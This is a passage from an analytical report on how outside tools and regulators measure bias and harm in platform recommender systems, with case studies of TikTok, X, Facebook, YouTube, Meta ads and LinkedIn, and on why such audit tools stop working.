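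On 6 November 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", in which its "For You" feed keeps recommending videos about sadness, isolation or body image to someone who has watched them before (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its annual revenue.

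Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials told journalists they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. They had also analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because their case concerned repetition and not the removal of content. They also ran tests but kept the methods secret so that platforms could not prepare for them.

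The Commission concluded that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. An outsider could test both claims with automated accounts. The Commission also wanted TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal. It explained in a press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), that the algorithm put viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something. TikTok's documents could confirm that explanation, while an outside test could only suggest it.

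The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the evidence for the February findings: TikTok's risk reports, internal data and answers to requests for information, along with scientific research and interviews with experts. It does not name any of the studies or mention a public tool. The findings themselves were still unpublished in early March, as the legal site Verfassungsblog (2026) noted, so a particular tool may have contributed without public credit.

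Neither set of findings is about bias in the sense of a difference between groups. The "For You" case is about what happens to one person after many similar recommendations, and the problem would be just as serious if it affected men and women equally. A dashboard showing that women receive more weight-loss videos than men would be relevant background, but it would not show how many such videos a person received in a row, which is closer to what the Commission had to establish.

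### The inquiries into X

The European Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023. On 17 January 2025 it requested more evidence, giving X until 15 February to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it. It also ordered X to keep documents about changes during the rest of 2025 (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*). Finally, it asked for access to some of X's technical interfaces so that officials could examine how posts were moderated and how accounts went viral (Engadget, *The EU wants to know just how X's recommendation algorithm works*).

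Sky News lacked these records later that year. Its test accounts showed what X recommended, but not what X's engineers had changed the week before or why. The order to keep documents matters because a platform can replace its ranking rule at any time, and nobody can reproduce an earlier feed without the old rule and the data it used.

In January 2026, the European Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender system and opened a new one into Grok, X's built-in chatbot (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). The extended investigation also covers X's use of Grok to recommend posts, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*. In its announcement, the Commission described what it would examine but did not find that the recommender system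 was biased.

The Grok case was still undecided in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed the chatbot in any of its three annual risk reports, although Grok was part of the service. A platform that decides what to include can leave a whole product out of its report. Outside observers are useful even if their measurements are rough, because they can notice a risk that the company has not mentioned.

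French prosecutors are pursuing a separate criminal inquiry. It began in early 2025 after complaints from members of parliament (Morales, *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*, 2026). Police searched X's Paris office in February 2026 with Europol, the EU's police agency. By then the allegations included both the promotion of far-right content and sexualised images made with Grok (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk*, 2026).

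Elon Musk did not appear when summoned for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation, led by investigating judges, and asked the judges to place Musk, former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). This step allows judges to gather evidence and does not establish that anyone manipulated the algorithm. It is unclear whether the original complaints relied on outside measurements of X's feed.

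### What a public tool can prove

A public tool can give a regulator a reason to question a platform, but a gap on a dashboard is not in itself a breach of the DSA. Articles 34 and 35 require the platform to assess risks diligently and take effective measures against them. The size of a gap does not show whether the platform has done this, because it could have studied a large gap carefully and tried sensibly to reduce it, or have a small gap by luck without ever having looked for one.

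The platform's internal data can also show where a gap arose. Suppose right-wing authors wrote 60% of the political posts in a neutral test account's feed. If they also wrote 60% of the posts the system gathered before scoring, the ranking did not add to the imbalance. If they wrote only 45% of those posts, scoring and later adjustments added 15 points. An outsider would see the same feed in both cases, but a regulator can demand the figure for the gathered posts.

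Companies may already have run the experiment outsiders would like to run. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which revealed that the company had withheld safety changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. The changes were meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with everyone else would show how well the changes worked, with far more people than any newsroom could recruit.

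Regulators do not always need to see inside the system. One official told journalists that the TikTok tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Testers can find out whether pressing a button reduces the number of similar videos by watching the feed. A careful outside test could be good evidence on such a question, particularly if the testers record every step and other people can repeat it. Isola's analysis also shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in a platform's risk assessment from the published report alone.

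Tools may have had some influence on the law. AlgoTransparency says the Commission consulted it while drafting the DSA, and that regulators have cited its publications when arguing for more transparency. The Commission also invited public comments at the time, so "consulted" could mean a private meeting or a reply to a questionnaire, and neither would show that the project's advice changed the text.

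Because the Commission keeps the details of its tests secret, independent researchers cannot check its method, although TikTok can examine the evidence against it. AlgoTransparency published its code, so anyone could look for mistakes, but engineers at YouTube could also have used the code to recognise its automated viewers and show them something different.

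## Does public exposure change what platforms recommend?

A platform may change its recommendations soon after a critical report for reasons unrelated to the report. In January 2019, YouTube wrote that it had made hundreds of changes to improve recommendations in the previous year. If it made 300, a change would follow any newspaper article within a day or two. Timing is therefore weak evidence that a report caused a change, unless the change also addresses the specific fault that outsiders exposed.

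Internal records are better evidence because they can show what employees were reacting to and what they changed, but companies rarely publish them. The best substitute is a comparison group, such as rival companies that have the same fault but received no publicity for it. If the fault shrinks as fast at the rivals, publicity was probably not the cause. In an ideal test, researchers would measure one fault at 20 companies and publish the results for ten chosen at random, though they would have to keep quiet about a known problem at the other ten.

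It also matters whether the change lasts. Reporters tend to notice a problem when it is at its worst, so the next measurement often looks better even if the company has done nothing. A company may also fix a fault for a few weeks and then let it return. Only repeated measurements over several months can rule out both possibilities.

### Facebook's recommendations of political groups

Facebook lets users form groups around a shared interest and recommends groups for them to join. On 28 October 2020, days before the US presidential election, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Senator Ed Markey at a hearing that the company no longer recommended political groups (Office of Senator Markey, 2021). The company said the same in blog posts on 6 and 11 January 2021.

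The Markup checked the claim with its Citizen Browser panel and published the result on 19 January. In December, 12 of the 100 groups that Facebook recommended most often to more than 1,900 panelists were political. The top 100 for Trump voters included 25 political groups, compared with 15 for Biden voters and none for people who had not voted. Members of some of the groups had called for storming the Capitol.

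A team at the company began investigating the "leakage" on the day the article appeared, and the matter went up to Zuckerberg for review, according to documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen later gave to Congress and that The Markup obtained.

The team found several causes, two of which explain most of the problem. Facebook immediately updated its list of political groups that its software was not supposed to recommend, but servers and users' devices stored earlier recommendations and in some cases replaced them only every 24 to 48 hours. Facebook could therefore add a group to the list and still recommend it for up to two days.

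The other cause was Facebook's definition of "political", which considered only what people had posted or viewed in a group during the last seven days. Suppose a group that supports a presidential candidate spends a week sharing holiday photographs. On the eighth day it drops off the list, and Facebook can recommend it again. On the ninth day someone posts about the election and the group returns to the list, but the stored recommendations may keep appearing until the eleventh. According to the documents, the definition led to a 12% turnover in the list. Almost 90% of the impressions (times users saw a political group recommended) came from groups that moved on and off the list from day to day.

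By 25 January, six days after the article, an employee had declared the problem "mitigated". Markey sent his letter demanding an explanation the next day, so it cannot have caused the fix, though it may have influenced what came afterwards. On 27 January Zuckerberg promised investors that Facebook would permanently stop recommending political groups, and Markey replied that he would be "watching closely". Facebook answered his letter on 10 February, blaming "technical issues". That fairly describes the stored recommendations, but Facebook had chosen the seven-day rule.

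These records are strong evidence that the article prompted the repair, because the team started work on the day of publication and dealt with the specific fault that The Markup had reported. Facebook was, however, already under pressure after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January, and two members of the House of Representatives wrote to Zuckerberg that month, citing a different Citizen Browser story. Without the leak, outsiders would have known only that Facebook made a fix after the article appeared.

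The fix only partly lasted. At first, both Citizen Browser and Facebook's own data showed that recommendations for political groups had almost disappeared. But The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* reported that just under a third of the 2,315 panelists had received a recommendation for at least one such group between 1 February and 1 June 2021. The newsroom searched group names for "Democrat", "Republican" and the names of leading politicians, then removed false matches such as groups about the singer Al Green, who shares a name with a congressman. This method misses political groups with other names, so the true share was probably higher.

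Facebook objected that the political groups made up only 0.2% of all those it had recommended to the panel, and that it had recommended more than three-quarters of them to only one person each. Facebook and The Markup could both be right, because Facebook had recommended over 460,000 groups to the panel, or about 200 per panelist. If each of 200 recommendations has a 0.2% chance of being political, the chance of receiving at least one political group is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%. Facebook's figure is the better guide to how much political material people saw, but The Markup's is the better test of a promise to recommend no political groups.

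The share of panelists has no equivalent figure from December, but the 100 most recommended groups can show how far the problem had shrunk. Only one of them was political in the later period, compared with 12 in December. Some of that fall probably happened because people had less reason to discuss an election in April than in the weeks after it. But the time since the election cannot explain why the recommendations nearly vanished within days of the inquiry. Exposure seems to have reduced them greatly, though not by as much as promised.

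### YouTube's cut in "borderline" videos

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false claims about the 9/11 attacks. The change would affect less than 1% of YouTube's content and would begin with a small set of videos in the United States. YouTube presented it as one more improvement for viewers, like an earlier effort to recommend less clickbait, and did not mention outside critics.

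AlgoTransparency states on its website, "We prompted YouTube to change their algorithm". According to its timeline, the Guardian first wrote about the project's data in February 2018, and on the same day Google announced labels to give context to conspiracy videos and propaganda. But the project also uses that page to attribute the progress at YouTube to "a large concerted effort by journalists, academics, and NGOs".

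The second account is more convincing. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published a timeline of press stories and YouTube's replies to them. The Wall Street Journal reported on YouTube's recommendations in February 2018, and a researcher published a study of far-right channels that September. BuzzFeed followed the recommendations and published its results on 24 January 2019, one day before YouTube's announcement. The change relied on human evaluators to help train the software, so YouTube could hardly have prepared it overnight, and BuzzFeed's article can have affected little more than the date. Legislators were also pressing the company, according to Faddoul and colleagues.

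AlgoTransparency may well have contributed, because journalists used its data. But nobody has leaked an internal YouTube log like Facebook's, and the timing also fits YouTube acting mainly because it feared Congress or wanted to reassure advertisers.

The size of the change is also difficult to measure. In June 2019, YouTube reported that the time people spent watching such videos because of recommendations had fallen by more than half. In December, after more than 30 changes, YouTube (2019) put the fall at 70%. It compared average watch time over 28 days in September and October with the level in January.

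YouTube's 70% figure covers only the United States and leaves out recommendations from channels a viewer already subscribed to. YouTube also decided which videos were borderline and did not state how many hours people had spent watching them in January, so a 70% fall could mean a drop from 10 million hours to 3 million or from 100 million to 30 million. Mozilla complained that no publicly verifiable data supported the claim. YouTube's spokespeople were still quoting the figure in February 2021, more than a year after the period it described, although the figure did not show whether the improvement had lasted.

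Mozilla was not neutral, since it had given a fellowship to Chaslot, AlgoTransparency's founder. In its timeline, Mozilla also treats all of YouTube's objections as evasions, though some were reasonable. In October 2019, for example, YouTube objected that most real recommendations are personalised, unlike those AlgoTransparency collected. But Mozilla's complaint about the 70% figure is sound, because nobody outside YouTube could calculate it.

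Faddoul and colleagues, including Chaslot, tested the claim as well as outsiders could by analysing more than 8 million recommendations that their automated viewer collected over 15 months. At the end of 2018, almost 10% of the recommendations from news and information channels led to conspiracy videos. The share began to fall steadily in April 2019 and briefly reached 3% in early June. The researchers judged this mostly consistent with YouTube's figures.

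The drop was smaller when they gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos. By that measure, the share peaked at about 6%, reached its lowest point in May 2019 and then rose again. By February 2020 it was only 40% below its level when YouTube made the announcement. AlgoTransparency's website still cites YouTube's figure of 70% and attributes the reduction to pressure on the company, although AlgoTransparency's founder helped produce the lower estimate.

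Both of the study's measures had peaked shortly before YouTube's announcement, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal after an unusual surge in conspiracy videos. Changes in individual channels' shares are better evidence that YouTube intervened. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the recommended conspiracy videos before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5%. Over the same period, five other channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of the growing channels mixed conspiracy videos with legitimate ones. A general loss of interest in conspiracies would be unlikely to reduce the first ten channels' share so sharply while other channels grew.

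The researchers also found few recommendations of videos about flat earth, miracle cures or 9/11, the three examples YouTube had named. Videos about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal in the US government, remained common. Faddoul and colleagues suggest that highly publicised subjects receive closer scrutiny. But the same pattern would appear if those subjects had been rare all along, or if YouTube thought them the most harmful. The cause of the rebound is also unclear from the study. Video makers may have learned to avoid YouTube's filters, YouTube may have replaced human checks with weaker automatic ones, or it may have relaxed its standards.

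### Naming companies whose software makes mistakes

Unlike the Facebook and YouTube cases, the follow-up to *Gender Shades* includes a set of companies that the first study had not named. It concerns software that identifies gender from photographs of faces, so it is only indirect evidence about recommendations.

The original study tested three companies' software in May 2017. The companies received the results privately on 19 December 2017, and the study was published in February 2018 with the companies named. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs of members of parliament, and also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had left out.

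| Company | Named in the first study? | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Raji and Buolamwini report the improvement in error rates for darker-skinned women as "17.7% - 30.4%". These are percentage points, since they subtracted the new error rate from the old one. In relative terms, IBM's rate fell by about half, and the rates at Face++ and Microsoft fell by about nine-tenths. A relative cut of 17.7% would have lowered IBM's rate only to about 28.6%.

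All three companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the results. IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* in their releases, which is reasonable evidence that the study influenced them, though an internal log would be better evidence. Amazon, which the study had not named, had an error rate in 2018 close to Face++'s and IBM's original rates, as we would expect if companies fixed the problem only after someone named them.

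However, nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon might have improved from 60% to 31%, about as many points as Face++ did, or it might not have improved at all. A proper comparison needs earlier scores for both groups. Raji and Buolamwini also did not choose the two companies at random. They picked Kairos partly because it had already responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, so the publicity had reached it too.

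The comparison cannot separate the effect of publicity from that of private criticism either. IBM had its new version ready 66 days after the researchers contacted it and about two weeks after the first press coverage, so it probably began the work before the public knew. The prospect of publicity may have sped up the work, but so may learning that its product was faulty.

IBM also measured its own progress more generously than the researchers did. It reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the researchers found 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence. The lower figure could have misled people if the researchers had not repeated their own test.

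A feed is harder to correct than a face classifier. Each photograph has a right answer, and the companies' classifiers became more accurate overall when they made fewer mistakes about darker-skinned women. Customers got a better product and could easily have bought a rival's. A platform that recommends fewer popular but misleading videos may lose viewing time, and its users cannot switch to a rival as easily. The face-classifier results therefore probably overstate what publicly naming a platform would achieve.

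The companies' improvements to their software can distort the results of bias display tools that depend on it. Who-Makes-Trends relied on Face++, whose errors on darker-skinned women fell sharply in mid-2018. A tool that kept using Face++ could have reported a sudden rise in the number of black women on Twitter when only the software had changed.

### A binding target and a voluntary one

Facebook advertising is a closer comparison, because Meta used the same system under a legal obligation in one area and by choice in others. Journalists, civil-rights auditors and researchers had criticised Facebook's advertising for years. Some researchers showed that its software could deliver an advertisement mostly to one race or gender even if the advertiser had not asked for that.

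In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over housing advertisements and settled with it, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. ProPublica quoted the prosecutor, Damian Williams, as saying that because of the lawsuit Meta would change its delivery system "for the first time" to address algorithmic discrimination. The penalty was only $115,054, the legal maximum. The more important terms required Meta to build a new system to narrow the gaps in ad delivery, meet numerical targets, and submit to checks by an outside reviewer. Court oversight would last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

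The settlement compares the people who could have received an advertisement with those who did. It calls the gap "variance":

Variance = ½ × (|e₁ − d₁| + |e₂ − d₂| + …)

Here e₁ is the first group's share of all the advertisements that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days, and d₁ is its share of the times Meta showed this advertisement. If e₁ is 42% and d₁ is 62% for black users, and white users make up the rest, the variance is ½ × (20 + 20), or 20 points. Of the advertisements that Meta has shown at least 1,000 times, 81% must have a racial variance of 10 points or less.

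Meta's system measures the gap while an advertisement is running and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to bring the audience closer to the baseline. Meta promised to use the same system for job and credit advertisements, but without a legal target.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's correction by buying 36 pairs of advertisements. Each pair ran the same advertisement with and without the correction. In the 18 pairs that tested race, the gap was always above 10 points without the correction and always below 10 with it.

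They then ran an advertisement for a hair product, which they expected Meta to show mainly to black women, and declared it to Meta under different categories. The gaps in the last column are based on their estimate that black users made up 42% of the baseline.

| How the researchers declared the advertisement | Black share of the audience | Gap from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Housing (binding target) | 43–44% | 1–2 points |
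| Job or credit (voluntary) | 55–60% | 13–18 points |
| No special category (no correction) | 60–65% | 18–23 points |

The housing result depends partly on a circular step. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected advertisements, which were therefore bound to look fairly close to it. The difference between housing and job advertisements avoids this problem because it appears in the raw audience shares. But that difference comes from a single advertisement, which the researchers repeated with three audiences, so other advertisements might show a smaller difference.

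Meta met the target in a way that limited the benefit. The correction reduced the average number of people an advertisement reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.0%. For the hair-product advertisement, both groups compared saw less of it in four of six tests. The settlement allows this because its target is based on how often Meta shows an advertisement to each group, not how many different people see it. Imana and colleagues found that they could reach more people in every group at a lower cost by dividing the budget equally among four combinations of race and gender.

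Another lawsuit led to changes in Facebook and Instagram in August 2026. Deese (2026) reported in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims that its platforms had harmed and addicted children. The terms include limits on teenagers' use and the option of a chronological feed, according to Stonelake (2026) in *Statement on Meta's Landmark Settlement with the US Government*. Stonelake, a former Meta director who has herself sued the company, notes that the agreement came only after years of litigation and with a federal trial under way. The claims were about child safety, not bias between groups, but the case suggests how much pressure it can take to change a feed.

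### LinkedIn and the women who posted as men

In 2025 many women tested whether LinkedIn gave men's posts more reach. The Independent described an early test in which two women and two men published the same post at the same time. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, yet the men's posts reached more people. Later Megan Cornish, a communications strategist, changed her gender on the site for a week, and her post views rose by 399%.

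The tests spread widely, according to The Washington Post's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*. LinkedIn responded that it does not use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is. Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?* reported LinkedIn's further argument that comparing a few posts side by side does not prove unfair treatment. There was no public sign that LinkedIn had changed its ranking in response.

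LinkedIn's objection to the tests was reasonable. Cornish had also used ChatGPT to rewrite her profile in a more assertive style, so the gender setting may have had no effect. Business Report (2025) describes a black woman named Cooper whose reach instead fell sharply when she posed as a white man and fell further when she posed as a black man. Some men and women saw no meaningful change. People whose views quintupled also had more reason to write about it than people whose views stayed the same, so the popular posts were a poor sample of the tests.

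The denial leaves the main question open, because software that never receives a user's gender can still favour a style of writing that men use more often. To answer it, researchers could ask several hundred people to publish pairs of similar posts and choose at random which one appeared under a male profile. Without such a test, LinkedIn had no specific fault to fix, and critics could not have told whether it had fixed one.

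### When do platforms respond?

The cases differ in four ways that might explain the results: whether the company had made a specific promise, whether outsiders had a clear measure, whether anyone measured again, and whether officials followed up.

| Case | Promise or duty | Clear measure for outsiders | Measured again | Official follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook groups | Promise to a senator | Yes | Yes | Letter from the senator | Large fall, partial return |
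| YouTube | None before the change | Partly | Yes | Pressure from legislators | Fall, partial rebound |
| Face analysis | None | Yes | Yes | No order to improve | Large fall in errors |
| Housing advertisements | Court settlement | Yes | Yes | Lawsuit and oversight | Gap within the target |
| Job and credit advertisements | Voluntary extension | No published target | One outside test | No binding target | Small change |
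| LinkedIn | Denial that it uses gender | No | No | None known | No known change |

A company seems to respond faster when it has made a specific promise. Less than two months after its story on Facebook's political groups, The Markup used the same panel for a story on Facebook's Covid-19 notices. Facebook criticised the size of the panel, and there is no sign that it made an urgent repair. It may have responded differently because it had never promised to show health notices to black and white users equally often. Other possible reasons are that a fault in a list of groups is easier to find and fix than an unequal audience, or that nobody has leaked the documents about the notices.

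Companies can change without having made a promise, as the face-analysis companies did. They had a clear fault, a test that others could repeat, and a commercial reason to improve. YouTube also tended to act quickly when journalists pointed to a particular item. In 2021 Politico reported that a French conspiracy film about the coronavirus had stayed on the site for months, and YouTube removed the videos before the article appeared. Judging by Mozilla's timeline, YouTube usually disputed researchers' methods when they made broader claims that its recommendations pushed people towards extremism. Removing one film is easy but doesn't change how the site recommends videos.

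Repeat measurements show what a company has left undone, though they do not necessarily make it act. Political groups mostly disappeared from Facebook's top 100 but remained among the thousands of groups that it recommended to only one or two people. YouTube's best-known conspiracy channels became less prominent, but others took their place. In both cases the most visible part of the problem improved most. The companies may have concentrated on what critics were counting, or their filters may have worked better on large and obvious targets. A follow-up should therefore include a measure that the first report did not use.

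Political attention is the hardest condition to assess. Markey sent his letter after Facebook's repair, and Facebook still made the later recommendations despite his public promise to keep watching. A binding target made more difference for housing advertisements, where Meta had to report its figures every four months. The best evidence for this is the comparison with job and credit advertisements, which the same company delivered through the same system without the same obligation.

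Six cases cannot show how often exposure works, particularly since people are more likely to document a report that had consequences than one a company ignored. A company can also respond to exposure by making the next measurement harder, as TikTok did when it restricted a tool researchers used to count hashtags.

Who-Makes-Trends met few of the conditions. Twitter had not promised that the people behind its trends would resemble its users, so the site's figures could not show that Twitter had broken a promise. The site did have a clear measure, and the same researchers collected trends again in July 2017, two months after they presented the site. Women were still under-represented among the users of many of those trends. Two months was probably too short for Twitter to redesign the list, and there is no evidence that it ever tried to because of the site.

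## Why do so many of these tools stop working?

Most of these tools depend on data that a platform can withdraw. Who-Makes-Trends relied on free access to tweets, which Twitter ended in 2023. A browser extension can record a feed without the platform's help, but its makers may face legal threats, and someone has to repair it whenever the platform changes its pages.

### Twitter ends free access

Who-Makes-Trends collected its tweets and trends through Twitter's application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs request data from the service. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter withdrew free API access for academic researchers in 2023. In the closing notice on their site, Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the tool's failure to "major changes in the Twitter API since 2023".

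Paying for the data was hardly an option. X's "Pro" access cost at least $5,000 a month, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026). That is at least $60,000 a year, not counting the work of maintaining the site.

There is no sign that Twitter was trying to silence Who-Makes-Trends. The restrictions affected researchers on every subject, so this closure was a matter of price and general policy. A company may reasonably charge businesses for data that costs money to supply, but high prices hurt free public tools most, because they can't pass the cost on to clients as commercial social media monitoring firms can. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that these firms sell companies the same data that researchers struggle to get.

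### TikTok removes its hashtag search

TikTok's Creative Center is a free site that shows advertisers what is popular on the app. In December 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute, a non-profit at Rutgers University, used the site's search function to compare hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. The institute concluded there was a "strong possibility" that TikTok promoted or suppressed subjects according to the Chinese government's interests, the Associated Press reported in *TikTok restricts tool used by researchers*.

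Days later, TikTok removed the search function. The researchers said this happened on Christmas Day, according to Engadget's *TikTok pulled a hashtag-tracking feature researchers used to study the platform*, and the news became public in January 2024. TikTok also removed pages for certain hashtags that researchers had saved, including "UyghurGenocide", "TiananmenSquare" and some about US politics and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. Visitors could now look up only the top 100 hashtags in each industry.

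TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said that some people had "misused the Center's search function to draw inaccurate conclusions". He called the study's method flawed and noted that users, not the company, create hashtags. The objection has some force because Instagram is years older than TikTok, so it has had more time to accumulate posts about older events, and the two apps' users differ in age and country. Any gap between the hashtag counts reflects these differences as well as any suppression.

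But TikTok had used hashtag comparisons to answer the accusation that its content was overwhelmingly biased against Israel. If the counts are too crude to prove bias, TikTok can't use them to disprove it either. It could have left the search in place and published its objections beside it. This is the clearest case of a company removing a tool because of criticism, since TikTok said it did so because of how critics used the tool.

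### Meta closes CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle let users follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see how many likes, comments and shares each post received. Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur created it in 2011. Facebook bought it in 2016 and let researchers and media partners use it for free, according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024). These groups used it to track Russian influence operations and accounts linked to QAnon, among other things.

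The closure of one tool can damage others. CrowdTangle did not compare what different groups saw, but people who built tools for that purpose relied on it. For example, The Markup compiled the list of news sites for Split Screen partly from CrowdTangle's own list.

Meta had disbanded CrowdTangle's team and stopped accepting new users before it announced the closure, Nieman Lab reported. The tool shut down on 14 August 2024. Meta said it wanted to focus on a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which it had designed to meet new transparency laws and its own privacy and security standards. The privacy argument is plausible, because a company can supervise a few hundred vetted researchers much more easily than a large, varied group of users.

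Meta's replacement for CrowdTangle, the Content Library, excluded most of CrowdTangle's users. Tens of thousands of people had access to CrowdTangle, but Meta had reportedly admitted only "several hundred" researchers to the Content Library, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*. Journalists could apply only if they worked for a non-profit newsroom or with a research partner. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) called the new service "virtually useless to journalists", though it said Meta had been more open than TikTok or Musk's X.

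Critics suspect that Meta closed CrowdTangle because of what people found with it. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle* argues that Facebook had stopped other projects once they began to produce unwelcome findings. The timing of a closure is weak evidence of motive, because a tool that regularly produces embarrassing stories will close soon after one of them whatever the reason. Meta may have wanted both to meet its new legal duties and to get rid of an embarrassing tool.

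### Facebook's disputes over browser extensions

New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install an extension that collected the political ads Facebook showed them. On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, pages and access to the platform. It objected that the extension evaded its detection systems and gathered usernames and links to people's profiles, according to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*.

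Facebook had reason to be careful about data on people who had not agreed to share it. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a researcher's quiz app had collected information about its users' friends, and in 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) imposed a privacy order on Facebook. Facebook at first cited this order as its reason for acting against the university's team.

Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, rejected that explanation two days later. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021) told Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. *U.S. FTC says Facebook misused privacy decree to shut down ad research* reports that Facebook had by then corrected itself, saying instead that the order required a privacy programme and that the researchers had broken the programme's rules.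 The company had therefore chosen to cut the team off, although its privacy concern may have been sincere.

According to Gizmodo, the researchers said that Facebook had warned them in October 2020 but acted only hours after learning that they would also study the platform's role in the attack on the Capitol. Facebook's objection came before that research, which supports the company. However, an urgent threat to privacy would have justified acting sooner than ten months after the warning, so the delay supports the researchers.

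AlgorithmWatch had a similar dispute with Facebook over the extension it used to study Instagram. About 1,500 volunteers had installed it since March 2020. Facebook twice criticised the project's methods, and in May 2021 it said the extension broke its ban on automated data collection. It also cited the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures from people who had never agreed to take part.

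AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were sharing only their own feeds and that its server deleted other people's data on arrival. This answers most of the privacy objection, but other people's data still left the volunteers' computers. It would have been safer for the extension to discard that data before sending anything.

Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that it would have to move to "more formal engagement" if they did not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue and decided that it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. It ended the project on 13 July 2021 and deleted its data. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Facebook denied making a threat and said it had looked for ways to let the work continue. A platform can therefore end a small project without suing, even if it might have lost the case.

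### The work of keeping a panel going

Citizen Browser also recorded Facebook feeds automatically, but there is no sign that Facebook forced it to stop. Angie Waller, who managed the project for The Markup, writes that the team had planned to run it for a few months but ran it for more than a year. Split Screen's archive ends in June 2022.

Her account shows how much work such a tool takes. Citizen Browser relied on parsers, programs that pick the useful parts out of a web page's code. Facebook often changed that code, at different times for different people, so the team had to test new parsers constantly and run several at once. The parsers also removed private information, so a faulty one could put privacy at risk as well as lose data. The credits list 11 people, including engineers, designers and editors. Waller spent much of her time on technical support for panelists, some of whom had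 to reinstall the program when they replaced a computer.

Members also kept leaving, and the median stay was 42 days. If half of a panel leaves in that time, a newsroom that wants to keep 1,000 people must recruit about 500 every six weeks, or roughly 4,300 a year. At The Markup's sign-up rate of about 5%, it would have to approach roughly 87,000 people a year. Turnover was probably slower than this, because The Markup calculated the median only three months into Split Screen's data, when many current members had joined recently.

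Grants often pay for building a tool or for one investigation, but the tool needs repairs and recruitment for as long as it runs. A builder with money for only one year could plan from the start to produce an archive, or could measure for two weeks every six months. Measuring at intervals would miss short-lived changes but would still show whether a gap was growing.

### Tools that do not need a platform's permission

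Panels and extensions such as CheckMyNews remain the best way to learn what a closed platform shows people. Platforms cannot shut these tools down as easily as they can close an API, but they can change their own code, block accounts or sue. Marsh and Seiling describe X as particularly aggressive in suing researchers. A builder can reduce the risk by collecting little data, removing other people's details before the data leaves the volunteer's computer, and finding a university or legal charity willing to defend the project.

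Open networks remove much of this problem. Bluesky's AT Protocol, the technology that made MySky possible, lets anyone collect the network's public posts as they appear, without applying for access or paying a fee. Someone could build a version of Who-Makes-Trends there, though they would still have to find out users' age, gender and race. Public posts also do not show what each reader saw, so a Bluesky version of Split Screen would need volunteers or the help of whoever runs a feed. And a tool on Bluesky cannot measure bias on TikTok or Facebook, which have far more users.

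### What European law offers researchers

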